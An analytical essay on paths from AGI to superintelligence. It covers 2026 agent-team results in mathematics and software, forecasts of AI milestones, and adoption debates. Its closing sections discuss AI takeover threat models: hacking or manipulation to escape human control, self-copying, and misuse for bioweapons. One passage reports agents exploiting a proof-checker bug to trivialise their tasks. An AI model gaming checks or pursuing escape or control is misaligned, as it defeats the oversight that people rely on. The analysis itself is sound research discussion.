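*From AGI to ASI* treats groups of AI agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Citing Drexler, Genewein and colleagues say such a group could emerge from a market in AI services without anyone designing it. In a market, prices and auctions would determine what agents work on. A central planner could direct them instead.

Central direction might work much better for AI than for people. A human manager can follow the work of perhaps ten subordinates, so an organisation of 10,000 workers needs about four levels of management, and information can get lost at each. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee in a fairly literal sense.

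Copying also lets an organisation add large numbers of specialists for a short time, which a hospital cannot do with human cardiologists. A company could train one copy in a speciality, replay many lifetimes' worth of experience to it, start thousands of copies of the result when demand rises, and halt them afterwards without losing anything.

According to Genewein and colleagues, human groups outperform individuals mainly because they work in parallel and their members specialise. Running more copies of an AI agent clearly allows parallel work. It is less certain to provide specialisation, which among today's agents is often superficial and may amount to giving the same model different instructions. Genewein and colleagues therefore attribute many of the current gains to parallel work. They also describe a possible loop in which specialisation saves resources, which can be used to run more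 agents, and the larger group can specialise further. They do not know whether this loop will matter much.

When specialists work as a group, communication takes up more of their effort as the group grows, and links between chips can become a bottleneck. The group also needs a way to tell good work from bad, and agents may exploit flaws in it. In one simulated conference, some agents used a bug in a proof checker to make their problems trivial.

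Another obstacle is that AI trained mainly on human writing may be unable to form concepts that people have not already formed. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier, and they doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reach general relativity. If individual systems did stall near human level for this reason, Genewein and colleagues think that larger groups of them might still go far beyond it. That seems plausible for work that needs a lot of effort with known ideas, but when the work needs a new concept, a million copies that all lack it may do no better than one.

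### What agent teams did in 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence on large teams of agents. The table lists the main results.

| Result | Agents | Time | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first proof in Lean | Dozens | 11 days | A coordination platform and occasional instructions |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | An outline, definitions, 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas |
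| Classification of finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | An initial blueprint and direction by staff |
| Euler equations, without an applied force | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | The choice of problem |
| Navier–Stokes equations, with an applied force | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | The choice of problem, and guidance between rounds |

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a team of Claude agents had written a proof that a computer could check, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them which parts to do first, and people gave no other mathematical input.

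Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project with five years of funding to do the same job, called the result extraordinary. But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from it, since the theorem already had a proof. The agents translated that proof faster than people.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. According to Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, the agents had general tools and a shared database. According to the Russian report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), one lead agent directed 999 helpers and at first gave each of the 60 statements to a group of 16 or 17. After 27 minutes, they had proved three. The lead then postponed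 the 47 that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes.

The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof depends. One agent had put the chance of finishing it below 1%. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they split it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and finished it 28.4 hours into the run.

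The classification of finite simple groups is a much longer proof. It gives a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a formalization of 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed repair and produced a new result in group theory. People played a larger part than in the Fermat project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

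OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations was different because nobody had a proof to translate. The question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a fluid starting at rest can break down in this way under a smooth applied force while its energy stays finite. OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, proves this for every positive viscosity. The proof establishes statements C and D of the official prize formulation, which is enough to resolve the problem. It does not settle whether a flow can break down without an applied force.

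OpenAI's staff steered the 10,000 agents during this search. They gave separate groups different versions of the problem. When a smaller team unexpectedly solved the related problem for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, compared with about six billion for the first Fermat proof.

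Teams of agents have also built complex software. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The compiler cost $20,000 and can build the Linux kernel. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that more than 1,000 agents took eight days to build a prototype operating system with drivers, windows and an installer.

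### Why formal proof divides well

In a formal proof, one agent can use a result before another agent has proved it. Suppose a theorem follows from lemmas A and B. One agent can show that A and B imply the theorem while a second proves A and a third proves B. If each task takes three hours, the whole proof takes three hours instead of nine. In the network puzzle described earlier, however, a solver cannot start step 50 until step 49 is done, because the result of step 49 determines where step 50 begins.

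In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) built the platform for the first Fermat proof around this property. The platform stores each theorem as a fixed statement, separate from its proofs. An agent can submit a proof, a disproof, or a sketch that derives the theorem from other statements, some still unproved. Lean checks that a submitted proof matches the statement exactly. The platform can therefore accept any valid proof, and nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it or understand how that agent works.

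People therefore need to check only the main goal, the definitions and a set of milestone statements. They can't skip this step, because Lean confirms that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found that only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics.

Even in formal mathematics, combining contributions can slow a large team. When agents share one body of code, a change to one file can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, so contributions go through a single queue. If each contribution takes a minute to process, the queue can handle 1,440 a day, whether there are 100 agents or 10,000. Chen and colleagues report that this queue became the bottleneck for earlier large groups. Prove2Me largely avoids it because adding a proof doesn't change the statement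 being proved or anything that relies on it.

A team also needs a common record of what it has done. Claude's first attempts at Fermat failed because the agents lost track of the project. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me, says the agents also duplicated work until they had a shared map of how the theorems depended on each other. The 1,000-agent team did not use Prove2Me, but its lead agent spent the first ten minutes setting up database tables for plans, notes, assignments, subtasks and finished work. A better model therefore made the special platform unnecessary, but the agents probably still needed a shared record.

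Other kinds of work can rarely be divided so cleanly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but do worse as long-lived peers with different goals and no clear hierarchy. A lemma is about as well defined as an output can be, but a marketing plan is much less so because whether one part is good depends on the other parts.

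Work is also easier to divide when there is already a plan. For a published theorem, the literature supplies most of the intermediate statements. In original research, someone first has to find statements that are true and useful, and a team may spend most of its effort on ones that lead nowhere. This may partly explain why Navier–Stokes took so many more tokens than Fermat.

### Returns to adding minds

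Human science is a discouraging precedent for large groups. Goetz's lists of discoveries and the 18-fold increase in chip researchers both suggest that scientific output has grown far more slowly than the number of scientists. Whether the same would happen with AI depends on the cause. The table lists some likely causes, with a rough judgement of each.

| Why output per researcher may fall | Whether it applies to copies of an AI |
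|---|---|
| People find the easier results first | Yes |
| Experiments take time and equipment | Yes |
| Several researchers do the same work | Yes, perhaps more often, because copies think alike |
| Nobody can read everything relevant | Less, because copies read quickly and can search a common record |
| New recruits take years to train, and may be less able | No |
| Researchers compete for credit | Less, if the copies share a goal |

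The first two causes come from the subject matter, so they remain however the work is organised. The last two concern people, and copies of an AI mostly avoid them. Genewein and colleagues use the chip example to argue this second point. Training 18 times as many human researchers took decades, but a company could run about 20 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by taking computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. At their estimate of tenfold annual growth in effective computing power, running 18 times as many copies would cost no more after about 15 months than running the original number did at the start. They add that this applies only to the thinking part of research.

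Identical copies of an AI model can all be unable to solve the same problem, a disadvantage that large human groups mostly avoid. Suppose ten different researchers each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Suppose an AI model also solves 10% of problems on a single attempt, but only because it has a 20% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. Ten copies then solve 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 45%. A hundred such researchers would almost always succeed, while no number of copies could solve more than 50% of the problems. Mixing models from different companies should help, since in the First Proof test OpenAI's and DeepMind's systems each solved problems that the other could not.

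The two Fermat runs allow a crude estimate of the returns to adding agents. If "dozens" of agents means 50, the second run had 20 times as many and finished in about a ninth of the time. In the growth model used earlier, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.74, close to the 0.8 assumed there. But the second team also had a better model and 47 ready-made lemmas, so the effect of the extra agents alone was probably smaller. Both runs also translated a known proof, which is unusually easy to divide among agents. A proper test would give teams of different sizes the same model and starting material, and would include unsolved problems.

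### Narrow, general or neither

The mathematical teams of 2026 were mostly not made up of specialists. Anthropic describes the model behind the first Fermat proof as general-purpose, and all 1,000 agents in the second run used versions of one model. Axiom comes closer to using specialists because it trains its own models to be good at mathematics, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, but its agents all work in a single field. These projects are good evidence that many copies of a model can do a large job much faster than people can, but they hardly test whether narrow systems can be combined into a general one.

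Such a team is already a narrow superintelligence at translating proofs into Lean, since it did in 11 days a job that mathematicians expected to take years. Each of its members can also write an essay or explain a tax form, so the team is narrow only in what it does better than people. Running more copies made it faster at one kind of work but did not make it superhuman at others.

Drexler's full assembly would be different because it could respond to requests that nobody had foreseen, so some of its parts would need considerable breadth. The service that writes specifications would have to handle fields as different as hospitals and shipping, and the service that develops new systems would have to work with whatever data each field had. The assembly could divide this breadth among many coordinators but would still need it, while its other parts could be as narrow as their makers liked.

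Whether a system built from specialists counts as AGI depends on how quickly it can gain new abilities. If it can meet most new requests about as well as a typical person would, and soon enough to be useful, it is general, even if no one can identify a single part that is general. If adding each new service takes a team of engineers and months of trials, it is still only a large collection of narrow systems.

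Today's agent teams fit neither description well. Their members are too broad to be narrow specialists, and the teams have shown superhuman results mainly in mathematics, where a machine can check each piece of the work. A harder test would be running a hospital department for a year without a checker to verify the team's decisions.

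## What each form implies for forecasts

Published forecasts for advanced AI range from 2027 to the second half of the century, partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they are predicting different events.

Three sets of forecasts from 2026 show this. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In August, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of US adults. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's view, which METR's report on Anthropic had just changed.

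| Milestone | What it requires | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A Nobel-level discovery | One outstanding success | By 2030, according to 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults |
| 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours | One skill | Median 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Every part of one profession | Probably during 2027 (AI Futures Project) |
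| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Almost every cognitive skill | 35–65% chance before 2028 (AI Futures Project) |
| AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Almost every cognitive skill | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it comes this century |

The last two rows describe similar abilities, but their dates are about twenty years apart, so the choice of milestone can't explain all the differences in dates. Comparing milestones within the same group of forecasters is a fairer test. The panel's experts put the software milestone 20 years before the one covering every occupation, and the superforecasters put it 19 years before. Anthropic's survey has a similar pattern. While 91% of staff expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, only a little over half expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current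 work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

The AI Futures Project expects a short gap between the narrow milestone and the broad one, because its forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher to build the remaining capabilities quickly. Anyone who estimates the gap between the two dates is therefore also forecasting whether skill at AI research carries over to everything else.

The 2050 figure is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The experts put the conditional probability at 75% before 2065, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the even-chance date at roughly 2057.

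### The slowest task sets the date

Suppose AI overtakes the best professionals at proving theorems in 2026, at writing software in 2028, at tax advice in 2031, at negotiation in 2036 and at managing a hospital ward in 2048. The first superhuman skill arrives in 2026, a majority of the five by 2031, and all five by 2048. If a breakthrough brings software, tax advice and negotiation forward to 2027, the majority date moves four years earlier, but the date for all five stays at 2048. Dropping ward management from the list would bring the final date forward twelve years, to 2036, with no change in the technology.

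Uncertainty makes the effect stronger. Suppose there are 20 occupations, and AI has a 90% chance of mastering each one by 2040. If the chances are independent, the chance that it masters all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If all 20 depend on the same breakthrough, the chance is 90%. A forecaster can therefore be optimistic about each occupation and still doubt that AI will master all of them, though less doubt is reasonable the more closely the skills are linked.

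If a milestone needs success in only one field, a forecaster can expect AI to reach it while thinking AI will probably fail in any given field. For example, if each of 20 scientific fields has an independent 10% chance of an AI discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, the chance of at least one such discovery is 88%.

Under the panel's definition, AI must perform better than a 90th-percentile professional did in 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in an occupation. One task that is hard for AI therefore doesn't delay the date when the definition is met, but one hard occupation does. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, which could delay the date further.

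### Karnofsky's milestone

A forecast of when AI will be able to do every occupation is a poor guide to AI's consequences if the last few occupations matter little. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a milestone that avoids this problem. PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", is AI that can do all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many, and it would not need to be able to teach a class or sell a house.

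Karnofsky chose science and technology because automating them could produce new inventions so fast that the world would soon become unrecognisable. The effect would be the same whether or not anyone agreed that the machines were generally intelligent. At the time, he put the chance of AI with effects on that scale at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

His milestone should come before full generality, since it leaves out most occupations. But science is a broad domain, and the slowest task can limit progress there too. If an AI had excellent ideas but could not run a laboratory, people might still have to do that slowest task. Measuring the pace of discovery directly avoids some of this problem. If useful discoveries came ten times as fast, the milestone would matter just as much with a few people still working in the laboratories.

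Usage figures are a weaker substitute. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude to find out why scientists use it more for some tasks than others. Data like these can show which parts of research AI has reached, but a heavily used tool may still produce few discoveries.

### Dates for automated AI research

AI research is the part of Karnofsky's milestone that forecasters expect soonest. Lifland and colleagues count an AI researcher as superhuman at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that this would happen before 2029. Lifland's median was around 2030, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. By November, everyone in the group expected it to happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

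METR's report was the biggest reason. The group used it to calculate that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of reaching that pace by that month below 4%. They then extended several trends, including growth in research taste and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. The simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, and a later date when the simulations also had to match slower progress in May.

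The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them rely on METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also raises concerns about the redactions in that report. thezvi puts the probability of the 2027 forecast somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if companies raced ahead and had nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

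Other people close to the work give similar dates for slightly different events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI system will train a stronger successor with no human involvement at 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company has already reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction.

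Anthropic's staff were more cautious in August than these dates suggest. Their median forecast, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, was that AI would be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030. Someone who gives this forecast expects people to still be doing some of the work then, and by Amdahl's law the remaining 5% would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 20.

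The evidence conflicts on which task will be automated last. At OpenAI, agents took on more of the coding and experiments between January and August, but researchers rarely gave them high-level planning. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), however, mentions preliminary tests in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, on tasks with answers that the testers could verify. Researchers may be slow to hand over planning that models can already do, or the tests may leave out the hardest part of planning.

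In the same update, the AI Futures Project says its forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel instead predicted what would actually happen, including any delays.

### What to track

A forecaster interested in speed superintelligence should watch tokens per second and the cost of a fixed piece of work. A good typist writes a little over one word per second, while a model that produces 100 tokens per second writes about 75 words. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year since 2023, or by a factor of 13 on another set of tests. But a cheaper answer does not necessarily come sooner, so the total time to finish a job is a better measure of speed than tokens per second or cost.

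The total time a task takes includes time spent waiting for people. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. In a 100-minute session, the agent would work for 20 minutes. Making it ten times faster would cut its work to two minutes, but the session would still take 82. Waiting probably wastes less time than this suggests, since people may leave one agent idle while they attend to another.

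For the collective form, the number of copies is the easier part to measure. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that by August 2026, agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in its research organisations. OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour.

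The other half is the gain from each added agent, which neither company's hours show. Suppose 100 agents finish a set of jobs in ten days, 200 finish it in six, and 400 in five. The first doubling raises daily output by 67% and the second by only 20%, so this team is close to its useful limit. Anthropic's output figures weakly suggest that the limit differs between jobs. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code changes per engineer rose 5.1 times, while deals per salesperson rose 1.7 times and hires per recruiter 1.4 times. These figures are only rough guides, because the company was growing fast and a code change can be trivial.

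Forecasts of quality superintelligence should count the problems AI solves that people had seriously tried and failed to solve. Forecasters have already badly underestimated progress on such problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert in the panel's first year gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6% a year. It happened twice in 2026, when OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem and Claude helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis.

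Two early successes are evidence that the experts expected narrow superhuman skill too late, though they do not refute a 60% forecast. They are weaker evidence about the experts' date for every occupation, which depends on other skills. Interpreting a count of solved problems also requires a record of failed attempts and of the effort behind each success. When 10,000 agents solve a problem together, the result may depend more on the number of agents than on their quality.

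The natural measure of narrow skill in general is the length of task that AI can complete, given separately for each domain. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need. By Clark's account, the length AI can complete with 50% reliability on METR's mostly software-related tasks has risen from about 30 seconds with GPT-3.5 to roughly twelve hours with the leading models. The length is much shorter at 80% reliability. The panel's experts predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos before their survey had closed.

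Forecasts should not use software results as a proxy for other domains, or even for ordinary software work. Naam finds that the length of real tasks models could do at 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A chart for law or hospital management might differ from both.

Task length has another weakness as a forecasting tool, which is that nobody knows what length would mean that a job is fully automated. The AI Futures Project therefore now gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. The time until full automation is then

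T = D · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, and D is the time the gain (the uplift minus 1) takes to double. In August, Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and D at five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

Today's uplift is uncertain. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in one study, which is probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. If the true value in August was 1.2, the forecast date is a year later. Doubling D, which sets the growth rate, from five months to ten makes the date 21 months later. The forecast is therefore more sensitive to the growth rate than to today's level, and the evidence for the growth rate comes largely from employees' estimates of their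 own productivity.

Forecasts of this kind change often. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Updating on new evidence is sensible, but a date that shifts by more than a year in one quarter should come with a wide range.

### Effective compute

Genewein and colleagues combine three trends into one growth rate that bears on every form. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, and developers spend about 2.5 times as many dollars. Better algorithms also reach a given level of performance with about a third of the computation. Multiplied together, these give the growth of effective compute, which is hardware adjusted for how well the software uses it:

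1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year, but the uncertainty compounds with the growth. If spending stopped rising, the yearly factor would be 4.5. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, as some estimates suggest, it would be 22.5. After ten years, effective compute would be about 3.4 million times today's level at the lower rate and about 33 trillion times at the higher rate, roughly a ten-million-fold difference.

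The figure is most useful for predicting how cheap existing abilities will become. Genewein and colleagues cautiously assume that the cost of running a fixed workload falls fourfold each year. They calculate that a job costing $1 billion in computing today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If that trend held, almost anyone could eventually afford large searches like the one that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, even if the best models never improved. Narrow superintelligence could therefore become widely available without becoming more general.

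Effective compute is a poor guide to when new abilities will appear. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in compute produces one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to compute, the same growth increases ability tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues say nobody can yet tell which of these patterns, or what mixture of them, to expect. Newer models may also need more computation for each task, which would use up part of the gain. A single number for compute doesn't show which skills will improve, so forecasters can't use it to predict separate dates for mathematics and management.

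### Whether adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasters pay too much attention to capability. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that benefits and risks come mainly from putting AI to use, which happens only as fast as institutions can change. They had examined about 50 cases in which organisations use predictions about individuals to make decisions, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason newer methods are adopted slowly. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

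They also think the world limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero needed only hours of self-play, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to show that each version was reasonably safe before testing it on more roads. New medical or economic knowledge may require experiments on people, and societies will not let AI developers run those experiments freely.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the doctor and blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues at AI Futures Project, mainly replies that the boldest users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot without waiting for approval, and 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The paper also notes that teenagers learn to drive within months. It concludes that self-driving cars have taken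 so long to develop because current AI learns inefficiently from data, which could improve.

The figure for doctors shows how many had used a chatbot, but not how much of their work it did. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Alexander and his colleagues reply that hours can understate influence, since an official could get an entire tariff policy from one short session. That is true of a few decisions, but most economic output takes many hours of work, so the share of hours is the better measure for forecasting growth.

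The gap between what machines can do and what they are used for is clearest in physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of all job tasks. If prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Offices have other obstacles. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* reports that Anthropic interviewed people at 58 organisations that use Claude and found tasks that AI could not speed up, as well as experts who resisted automation. Only 2% of the organisations said AI had led to layoffs. The interviews left out customers who had given up on Claude, so they may understate the difficulties.

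None of this slows AI research very much, because the companies that build the models are also their keenest users. The AI Futures Project's reply is strongest here, since an AI company needs no regulator's approval to let a new model write its code, and the agent hours at OpenAI and Anthropic show how quickly their staff adopted the practice. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually. Alexander and his colleagues agree there will be no sudden jump, but point out that continuous progress can still be extremely fast. A forecaster could accept both positions by allowing years, perhaps decades, between a new ability and its effects on hospitals and factories, but only weeks or months before it is used to build the next model.

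## How dangerous a system could be without general intelligence

The danger from a narrow superintelligence depends mostly on its domain. Superhuman hacking, for example, could do far more harm than superhuman chess. Skill at AI research, or intelligence amplification, is only one of Bostrom's six "superpowers". The first two columns below follow the summary in *Superintelligence 8*. The last column is a rough judgement, not Bostrom's, of how much breadth each superpower needs.

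| Superpower | Use to an AI seeking control | Breadth it seems to need |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Moderate, as in other kinds of engineering |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Very wide, since plans depend on people, machines and institutions |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do | Small for one conversation, wide for a whole country |
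| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, or escaping human control | Fairly small |
| Technology research | Building weapons, surveillance systems or spacecraft | Wide, because it draws on many sciences |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover | Depends on the trade |

An AI with the first superpower could eventually develop the other five. It is less clear what a system could do with one or two of the others and no way to gain the rest.

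Bostrom also asks how little ability an agent would need to gain lasting control of the future. He imagines a "wise singleton", an agent that is patient, careful about threats to its existence, internally coordinated and free of opponents. A set of skills passes his threshold if a wise singleton with those skills could take over much of the accessible universe. He thinks the threshold is low enough that human intelligence would pass it, and so would some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas.

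This claim is weaker than it appears because the threshold assumes a wise singleton, which has no rivals left and can spend centuries making up for whatever it does badly. Bostrom's definition also grants it patience and good judgement about risk, which are broad abilities. A narrow system could pass the threshold and still have no means of taking control from eight billion people who wanted to keep it. In Bostrom's own takeover scenario, the AI is no longer narrow by the time it acts openly, because it first improves itself, perhaps until it has all six superpowers, and then plans in secret.

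### Whether takeover needs breadth

Suppose an AI with superhuman hacking skill and little else seizes a million computers. Their owners disconnect them, companies restore their data from backups, and governments search for the machines the AI is running on. To keep control, the AI has to predict what all these people will do, decide whom to deceive or pay, and change its plans when its predictions are wrong. Planning like this over months requires an accurate model of people, institutions and machinery, and a way to search for plans that would work. A system with both is close to having general intelligence.

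An attacking system would also face other AI systems. If specialised systems keep arriving before general ones, the defenders would probably have superhuman help with security, fraud detection and military tactics. This argument is weakest for strategy, because a superhuman planner for the defence would need the same broad model of the world as the attacker and might not exist any sooner. But a language model can write and criticise plans at a user's request without pursuing a plan of its own, so the defenders might well have such a planner first.

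Greater skill does not always win. Stockfish would probably lose to a competent club player who started with two extra queens. Small Spanish forces did overthrow the Aztec and Inca empires, but they relied on local allies, interpreters and some grasp of local politics, so their victories are poor examples of what narrow skill can do.

One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* fears that a system that could only trade shares might gather trillions of dollars, which would give its owners power elsewhere. Another replies that the world would shut down electronic trading before it tolerated such dominance by one trader. The reply is more persuasive about the AI than about its owners. People can change the rules under which a narrow system wins, but owners with trillions of dollars could fight the change.

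In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) disputes the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance. Davis points out that a much larger earlier increase had no such effect. Bostrom also compares a superintelligence's lead over people to a person's lead over a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's lead over a mouse. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* objects that Davis overstates Bostrom's claims, for example by attributing to him the idea that intelligence brings "omnipotence". The objection is fair, but the elephant comparison does not depend on those claims.

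If power does not rise steadily with overall intelligence, it may depend on particular abilities. One comment on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that humans became dominant by getting better at storing and passing on information, rather than through general intelligence. In that case, a system could gain a great deal of power from one well-chosen skill, while a system that was brilliant at a hundred others remained weak.

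### Unstoppable without being general

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) argues that an AI could be unstoppable without all the abilities in Bostrom's definition. The paper calls a system "prepotent" if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if people could not stop or reverse the change even if everyone alive agreed to try. It suggests that an AI might become prepotent by outdoing the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined, by copying itself and consuming physical resources too quickly for people to intervene, or by manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources.

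Their example of rapid copying is a virus, which can destroy a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense. The virus only has to get past the immune system, which is a problem in a single domain.

Copying is the only one of the three abilities that is clearly narrow. An AI that outdid all the world's engineers would have mastered hundreds of fields, and one that talked whole nations into surrendering control would have to understand a lot about politics. The virus also had the advantage that its ancestors had evolved in living hosts for a very long time, whereas an AI that spread through the physical world would be dealing with mines, factories and armies for the first time. Spreading through computer networks would be easier, since an AI could practise on simulated ones. Critch and Krueger therefore make a good case that an unstoppable system could lack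 many human abilities, but a weaker case that it could have just one.

### Harm that needs no takeover

People can supply the general abilities that a narrow system lacks. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that loss of control depends on AGI, but argues that a malicious expert could develop a new biological weapon with a model that was powerful only in biology. Large cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either. In these cases a person chooses the goal, makes the plan and deals with surprises, and the model only has to do what the person can't.

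A model that supplies one missing skill can greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a destructive project. Suppose the project requires three rare skills, each found independently in one person in 100. One person in a million then has all three. If a model provides one of the skills, one person in 10,000 has the other two, so a hundred times as many people could carry out the project. In biology, the need for materials, equipment and laboratory experience would still stop many of them. Attacks on software face fewer such obstacles, because the work happens on computers and copying a program costs almost nothing.

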